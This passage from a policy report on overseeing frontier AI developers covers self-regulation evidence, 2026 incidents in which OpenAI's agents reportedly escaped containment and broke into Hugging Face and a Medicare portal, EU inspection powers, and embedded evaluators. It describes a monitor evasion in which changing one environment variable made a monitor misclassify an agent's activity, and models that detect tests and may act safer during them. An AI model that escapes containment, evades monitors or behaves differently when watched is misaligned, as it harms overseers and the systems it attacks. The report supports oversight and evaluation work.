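King and Lenox measured how much toxic pollution each plant released, compared with what was normal for its size and type. Members started dirtier than other companies and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme probably had not made its members improve faster.

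Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, criticised that second test because few plants had changed status during the study, which left little to compare. They also tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. If struggling companies join to get help, for example, a simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. They therefore used factors that affected a company's decision to join but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They found that the programme *raised* pollution at members' plants.

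The same two economists found, by contrast, that Responsible Care made accidents less likely (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*).

| Study | Plants and years | What it measured | Members compared with similar non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Slower improvement in the simpler test; no significant difference in the stricter one |
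| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution, weighted by toxicity | 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants (69.3%); 0.66 fewer by a second method |

The accident study matters most here because all the plants in it were legally required to report serious accidents to the government, and members also took part in Responsible Care. Comparing members with non-members is therefore fairly close to comparing reporting plus convening with reporting alone.

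But Responsible Care combined several measures. Plants had to audit their own safety, and each chief executive had to sign a yearly report on the company's performance. Executives of leading companies also pressed laggards to follow the codes at quarterly regional meetings, according to the slides accompanying Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Any of these measures could have prevented accidents, and the study cannot separate their effects.

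The size of the effect is uncertain too. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants: 1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit appears only after the economists adjust for the kinds of companies that joined, and their two methods give estimates that differ more than fourfold. The larger estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents. This evidence is encouraging but not strong enough to justify a policy by itself.

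Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme could reduce accidents while increasing pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and liability costs, and managers can achieve a lot just by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the pollutants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded that voluntary programmes work best as a complement to regulation.

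AI developers are likely to respond similarly. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, every developer has a strong reason to keep its agents from breaking into other companies' systems, so a meeting about how to do that could change what they do. A meeting would probably do less to reduce dangers that mostly harm people other than the developers.

### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Belonging to the Forum was therefore not enough to prevent the breach. This doesn't show that convening fails, because nobody can say how many breaches there would have been without the Forum.

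The timeline below combines the public accounts with California's untested allegations.

| 2026 | What happened | Who knew at that point |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI notices irregularities, according to Mission Local | OpenAI |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion | Hugging Face |
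| Days later | OpenAI connects the attack to its own testing | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, according to KQED | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| August to mid-September | OpenAI works with Anthropic and Google on safety, by its chief lobbyist's account | The three companies |
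| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | OpenAI; the agency reads the email the next day |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes during training, California alleges | OpenAI, within minutes |

The best opportunity to prevent the Hugging Face attack was in May. OpenAI had seen irregularities, but it is unclear whether it understood what they meant. At a meeting, engineers from another developer might have recognised the pattern if they had seen something similar. A reporting rule based on harm would not have covered the irregularities, because there was probably no harm yet to report. But a meeting would have helped only if OpenAI had thought the irregularities worth mentioning to its competitors, and it did not act on them well enough to protect itself.

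An early warning could have helped other developers more. Hugging Face could describe how the agents broke in, but OpenAI was much better placed to explain how they had escaped. A detailed alert from OpenAI would have been enough to warn any developer that fetched software packages in a similar way. A meeting could then have helped engineers check their own systems.

How much a warning would have helped Anthropic, Google and Meta depends on how similar their systems were to OpenAI's. Anthropic had its own containment failures to compare with OpenAI's. Google and Meta said nothing in July. They may have had no failures, not noticed them or chosen not to disclose them.

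A warning would be much more valuable if several developers used the same contractor to build or run their hacking tests, because a single mistake could put all of them at risk. The contractor could warn its other customers on the day it found the problem, without calling a meeting, unless its contracts required secrecy. An AI safety institute could ask developers which contractors they share and get them to agree in advance to allow such warnings.

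A meeting of developers would have done little for Australia, because the agency that ran the Medicare portal was not a developer and would not have attended. The agency needed a direct message from OpenAI.

The escape that California alleges happened on 20 September is the hardest case to blame mainly on a lack of information, because OpenAI already had the lessons of July and had reportedly been discussing safety with two competitors for weeks. Another meeting would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to install an automatic stop.

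## Inspection by a public authority

Other developers can advise OpenAI to install an automatic stop, but they cannot require one or check that it works. A public authority with inspection powers can check, because the developer is not allowed to refuse an inspection.

That rule distinguishes inspection from evaluation by agreement, which Anthropic could skip when it released Mythos 5.1, and from most audits. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but an inspector would not have needed the company's consent. A developer cannot avoid an audit that the law requires, but it may still be able to choose and pay the auditor.

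Some inspection laws let officials enter a building with police help. Others only let them fine a company that keeps them out, so a rich company could choose to refuse and pay the fine.

### What an inspector could examine

| What | What an inspector would look for | Risk it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Results of the authority's own tests, with safeguards on and off | Dangerous abilities; safeguards that are easy to break |
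| Training records | Computing power used, changes in training methods, unpublished test results | A model the company should have declared; early warnings that it ignored |
| Logs of agents' actions | What agents did in tests and internal work, when alarms went off, who responded | Escapes that nobody noticed or reported |
| Security | Who can copy the model weights, how test environments connect to the internet | Theft of a model; agents reaching real systems |
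| Staff | Accounts from engineers, without their managers present | Pressure to skip checks; warnings that never reached senior managers |
| Premises | Whether the controls described on paper exist, and which computers are running | False or outdated statements to the authority |

For the breaches of 2026, an inspector would have found the logs most useful. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost two months late, when it reviewed old runs. An inspector could not have read billions of runs, but could have asked OpenAI in June how it searched them and then checked a sample.

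An inspector can seldom tell from logs why people did nothing. OpenAI reportedly saw irregularities in May, and an inspector would have had to ask the engineers how they had interpreted these.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list for private auditors, which includes training processes, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews. They warn that a rigorous test of one model can still give a false picture of the company's overall risk.

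### The EU AI Office's legal powers

Among the British, American, Japanese and European bodies compared earlier, only the EU AI Office has powers of this kind over frontier developers. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's online guide to the AI Act has the official text of the main ones on its pages *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act gives some of the powers to the office and others to the Commission as a whole.

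**Requests for information.** Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must supply the information. It can answer through lawyers, but remains responsible for their mistakes.

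Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or through independent experts whom the Commission appoints. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test a model only if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can then request access through an API (the connection that other programs use to reach a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. Separate implementing rules set out the details.

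**Required measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Requiring an evaluation first is fair to the developer but could be slow when agents are already escaping. A withdrawal affects only the European market, so an American company could comply and keep using the model internally in California.

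Before any of these steps, the AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If, during a dialogue under Article 93, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Developers can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company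 more than a fine.

### Can the AI Office visit a developer?

The AI Office can make on-site visits, but its clearest power to do so covers AI systems rather than the models inside them. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering premises or interviewing staff, but *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, does. It allows officials to enter business premises, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police.

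Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared this draft inspection power with the powers in competition law, which EU officials have long used to search the offices of suspected cartels. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

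A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the part that generates its answers. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT seems to belong to the first group. An inspector who suspected that ChatGPT broke the Act could visit OpenAI and might learn a lot about the model. It is much less clear that an inspector could visit to investigate an escape during the training of an unreleased model, because that model is not part of any product.

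Officials' power to enter premises is also limited to the European Union. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices, but they do most of their research in the United States, where constitutional law restricts government searches. The AI Office can still ask for records kept in California and fine a company that withholds them.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, probably on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler writes from direct experience.

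One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but Article 91 has no optional version for models, so the title probably did not make the replies voluntary.

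By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the escapes, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

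In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission needed to question OpenAI and Anthropic again. She said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing.

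Her last point shows the main weakness of a request for information. A company can answer every question honestly and still leave out an escape it has not noticed. To find that escape, the authority has to examine the logs itself or make the company search them properly.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". As of that report, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a required measure or a fine.

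The proceedings could depend on a legal question that lawyers were already disputing in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market, and the escapes happened during internal tests. But developers of the highest-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of that risk assessment. If the exemption applies, Europe's powers will be weakest during the months before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

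Some campaigners think the office should already go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also say the EU should build the capacity to verify developers' statements about computing power and test results, because the most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves.

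### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants rather than relying on written questions. It began doing this in the late 1970s, and normally keeps at least two inspectors at every operating site. They are government employees who live nearby and work at the plant full time. The NRC moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

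Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors a rent-free office and let them go wherever a regular employee with the same training could go. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, reads the overnight logs and goes to the plant's morning meeting. The inspector then checks that backup pumps and generators are ready, watches maintenance work and follows up on problems the plant's staff have recorded. If the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, someone from the NRC is already there or can arrive quickly. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection.

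The NRC grades each inspection finding by its importance to safety, on a colour scale from green to red. A serious finding leads to more inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. It publishes most inspection reports, but not those on security.

Resident inspectors have many chances to notice a problem, but they can still miss a serious one if they don't look in the right place and insist on an answer. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel while resident inspectors were working there. When workers found the cavity in 2002, only a thin steel lining at that spot was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant's operator had put off cleaning and examining the lid properly, and the inspectors had not made it do the work.

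Each morning, a resident inspector at a frontier developer could read the alarms from the systems that monitor its agents. Before a large test, the inspector could check that the agents had no route to the internet. Developers have made voluntary promises to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but a resident inspector would not need the developer's permission and could stay after finding something embarrassing.

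The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor keeps much the same equipment for decades, and its licence sets out how the owner must run it. An AI developer changes its systems every week and usually has no such licence. A resident inspector at an AI developer would therefore need written rules to check against, such as a requirement that a test stop automatically when an agent leaves its environment.

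### Laws that require private audits

Some legislators prefer to have private organisations check developers. Illinois's SB 315, the main American example for frontier AI, requires private audits of developers, so the state does not have to hire a large technical staff. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

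In a neighbouring field, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't. The Commission receives the report, and the public can read a version of it.

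An auditor can look more closely than an authority with a small staff, but the developer usually pays for the audit. Developers could look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around for auditors, waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also want governments and companies to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

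Auditors still depend on information from the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An inspector faces many of the same technical problems but can threaten to penalise the company for false answers.

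Audits and public inspection work well together. An audit law could require auditors to send their full reports to an authority, and inspectors could then visit developers whose reports were alarming or suspiciously clean. Without an authority that can act on the report, a developer that fails an audit might face little more than embarrassment.

### Do inspections reduce harm?

No one has run a controlled trial of inspections at AI companies. Two field experiments in other industries give good evidence on what inspections can do, but their results differ.

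Inspectors usually visit workplaces where someone has had an accident or complained. A simple comparison can therefore make inspections look useless, because the inspected firms were more dangerous to begin with, or too effective, because injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, published in 2012 by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, examined inspections assigned at random. Johnson later studied the workplace regulator's press releases.

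California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by choosing some of its targets at random within dangerous industries. The economists compared each of 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with a similar workplace in the same industry that had been eligible but not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because an inspection might make an employer keep better logs and so appear to raise injuries.

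Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The economists found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close. They estimated that an inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, far more than it cost the state.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with extra inspections, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. About half of the 960 industrial plants in the experiment continued to receive the usual inspections. The others received roughly twice as many for two years, and the extra visits went to plants at random instead of to those the regulator suspected. The economists then had independent teams measure the plants' pollution.

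The extra inspections had little effect. Plants that received them were slightly more likely to meet the legal limits, but their average pollution did not clearly fall. Inspectors found more violations and the regulator sent more warnings, but it rarely imposed costly penalties such as temporary closure. It reserved those for extreme polluters, and the random visits found few such plants.

The economists also built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose its usual targets. They estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year when the regulator chose for itself, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits what inspectors found on their visits. The regulator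 still had poor information about pollution, and the economists concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

### Why the results differ, and how to choose targets

The California experiment tested the effect of a random inspection at workplaces that an inspector might otherwise not have visited for years. The Gujarat experiment tested the effect of adding inspections to the usual ones, which the regulator had already directed to the plants where it expected a visit to matter most.

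The problems the Californian inspectors found were probably also easier to fix. An employer can put a guard on a saw in an afternoon and may save on insurance, while cleaning up industrial waste costs money every day. The penalties probably mattered too. Even with an extra inspector, a Gujarati plant slightly over the limit could expect only a letter.

A hypothetical example shows why penalties matter. Suppose a developer saves €100 million by leaving out a safeguard, and would be fined €1 billion if inspectors found out. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is €50 million, so the developer still gains by leaving the safeguard out. At 20%, the expected fine is €200 million, which is more than the developer saves. But if the authority fines only companies that have already caused a disaster, the expected fine for a missing safeguard is zero, however many inspectors it sends.

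An AI authority's inspector could visit all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and xAI every year, whereas Gujarat had to choose among hundreds of plants. It would be harder to choose what to examine inside each company, since a single developer may have thousands of tests running.

The authority should direct most inspections to places with signs of trouble, such as an incident report, an alarm that nobody followed up or a complaint from a company attacked by an AI agent. A smaller share should be random, so that no team can be sure its tests will escape inspection. Random inspections also help show whether the authority's warning signs are reliable. If they find serious problems in places that looked safe, the authority should improve its information before adding inspectors.

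The AI Office has some sources of this kind. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for people who work with developers, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model developers, so a company like Hugging Face, whose evidence could be the best available, may have to write to the office informally when an agent breaks into its systems.

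### Objections specific to AI

Critics doubt that governments can find enough qualified inspectors, given what AI companies pay. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes with weak institutions or poor enforcement were less successful at getting companies to comply, so a shortage of skilled staff is a serious problem. Their own model for government-enforced AI security, one of several American and British proposals, includes in-person inspections.

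But the authority would need few staff. Two resident inspectors at each of seven companies would be 14 people, plus specialists to support them. Many of the jobs, such as checking whether a test environment can reach the internet, would suit a security engineer who has never trained a model. The AI Office can also call on outsiders. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. However, outside experts may have worked for the developers or hope to, so the authority would need to keep them off those companies' cases.

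AI systems also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine subjects that change slowly, such as management, conduct a new review after major releases and serious incidents, and use software to monitor the parts that change fastest. This division would also suit inspectors. For example, a model update should not change who has the authority to stop a test, so inspectors could check that periodically.

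A harder problem is that a model may behave differently during an inspection. When UK AISI tested Astra, the model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and a model that detects an official test could appear safer than it is. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

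An inspector can do something similar by reading records of a model's ordinary work, which the developer's staff assigned before anyone planned an inspection. This is an advantage over an institute that receives a nearly finished model and has to invent tasks for it. The method still has limits, because a capable model might suspect a test at any time, and Astra can solve fairly hard problems without writing down its reasoning. Logs of what an agent did to other computers should stay more reliable than the agent's explanation of its actions, provided that it cannot alter the logs.

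Developers also fear that inspectors will leak their secrets. A stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival or a hostile state the results of years of work. If an authority kept copies from every developer, spies could target them all in one place. Inspectors can avoid most of this danger by viewing sensitive material on the company's own computers and taking away only their notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

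Such precautions may not satisfy the US government. Nearly all the leading developers are American, and the government asked them to withhold new models even from Britain. Bloomberg notes that formal European proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. European inspectors who asked to see unreleased models would probably meet even more resistance.

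## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems or staff. In autumn 2026, two American developers agreed to admit private evaluators, though American developers might resist European inspectors. Unlike a resident nuclear inspector, an embedded evaluator needs the company's agreement, so the company can bargain over what the evaluator may see and publish.

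### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

The nonprofit METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough to manage the risks, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. The Hugging Face breach was a concrete example. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wrote in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had made a similar point within days of the breach.

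Outside tests are also less informative when a model suspects it is being tested, as Astra often did. Apollo Research (2026) lists four other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, that speculated in their written reasoning during evaluations about whether they were being tested. More capable models may notice without writing it down. An embedded evaluator, like an inspector, could look at records of ordinary work instead.

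Many risks also depend on which tasks a company gives its models, what it permits them to do, and who responds to an alarm. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so it was much less likely to check that activity. Someone testing the finished model could not have found this flaw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's description of it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

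Developers may not look hard enough for such problems themselves. According to *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, developers study training mainly to fix problems with a model's abilities and usability. If a model learned to deceive its developers but this did not show in the final product, they might have no commercial reason to investigate. These claims are based partly on the writer's impression of how rushed the work is. The post also argues that even a developer that checked thoroughly could not give outsiders a good reason to believe its results.

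Working on the company's own computers is also safer for both evaluators and inspectors, because remote access may require login details that attackers could steal. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Better access does not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a result holds outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

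### How to design an embedded assessment

Before an assessment starts, the company and the evaluator must agree on what the evaluator will examine, how, when and for how long, and what happens to the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator check at least three things: whether the company's monitoring of its internal agents catches harmful behaviour and anyone acts on the alarms, whether agents can get around the limits on what they may do, and whether models behave as intended throughout training, including when they might have reason to deceive.

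They propose that evaluators have the same access to computer systems, documents and colleagues as an employee doing similar risk work. A developer could refuse a request only by giving a specific reason. If evaluators had to justify each request instead, a company could hide a problem that they did not know to ask about.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment to periodic reviews, because an evaluator who stays can keep up with changes and check whether a fix works. An evaluator who already has a pass, a computer and a signed contract can also start investigating an incident immediately. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, they recommend periodic reviews with extra visits after serious incidents. Periodic reviews cost less, but a company that knows the date can prepare for them.

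An evaluator's independence depends mostly on who controls its report. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board. As the system matures, those the board did not deal with would go to a government body.

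Developers worry that an evaluator might later join a competitor and reveal their trade secrets. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar rule to keep evaluators from joining a rival. If the rule is strict enough, they note, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move to a rival directly.

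The fear of lawsuits, which also discourages incident reporting, is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems.

They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to withdraw after a bad finding, when the public would most need to know about it.

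### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they broadly supported the idea.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) signed it. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. According to NPR, they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. This promise is weaker than Altman's, because the companies could keep it by emailing documents to an auditor.

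A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but also praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". In practice, the public has to rely on the companies, and on evaluators the companies choose, to find out whether anyone is following the accord.

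Turning the pledges into contracts immediately caused disputes. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as talks went on.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their explanation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak, and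 evaluators learn much less from frightened staff.

### What the two companies agreed

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic compares this to regulators placing permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Unlike banks, whose examiners are chosen by a government, Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

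Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is at this level.

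OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own task. It promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with engineers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the detail from OpenAI and Apollo.

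Apollo will send six people to investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. The research organisation Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.

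Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an independent assessment.

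The table compares the terms. OpenAI's differ between assessors, and Apollo has published its own in the most detail.

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Varies: for example, selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security, technical or trade-secret reasons |
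| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks | Apollo and Transluce can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. METR: one selected training run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in principle |
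| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | After redaction. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
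| Who can end it? | Anthropic could stop, as no law requires it to host METR | OpenAI could stop, as no law requires it to host assessors; Apollo's pilot also has a fixed length |

The rule on conversations could matter a great deal. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or it appears in a log. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

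Even so, Apollo's terms are better than those of OpenAI's earlier pilot. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed them in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

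Anthropic's arrangement is also limited by the small number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Six people could not vouch for the whole company, but they may be enough for a narrower review, since one person found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

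On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It had reviewed Anthropic reports before it had this access, so these reviews alone do not show how much the access adds.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

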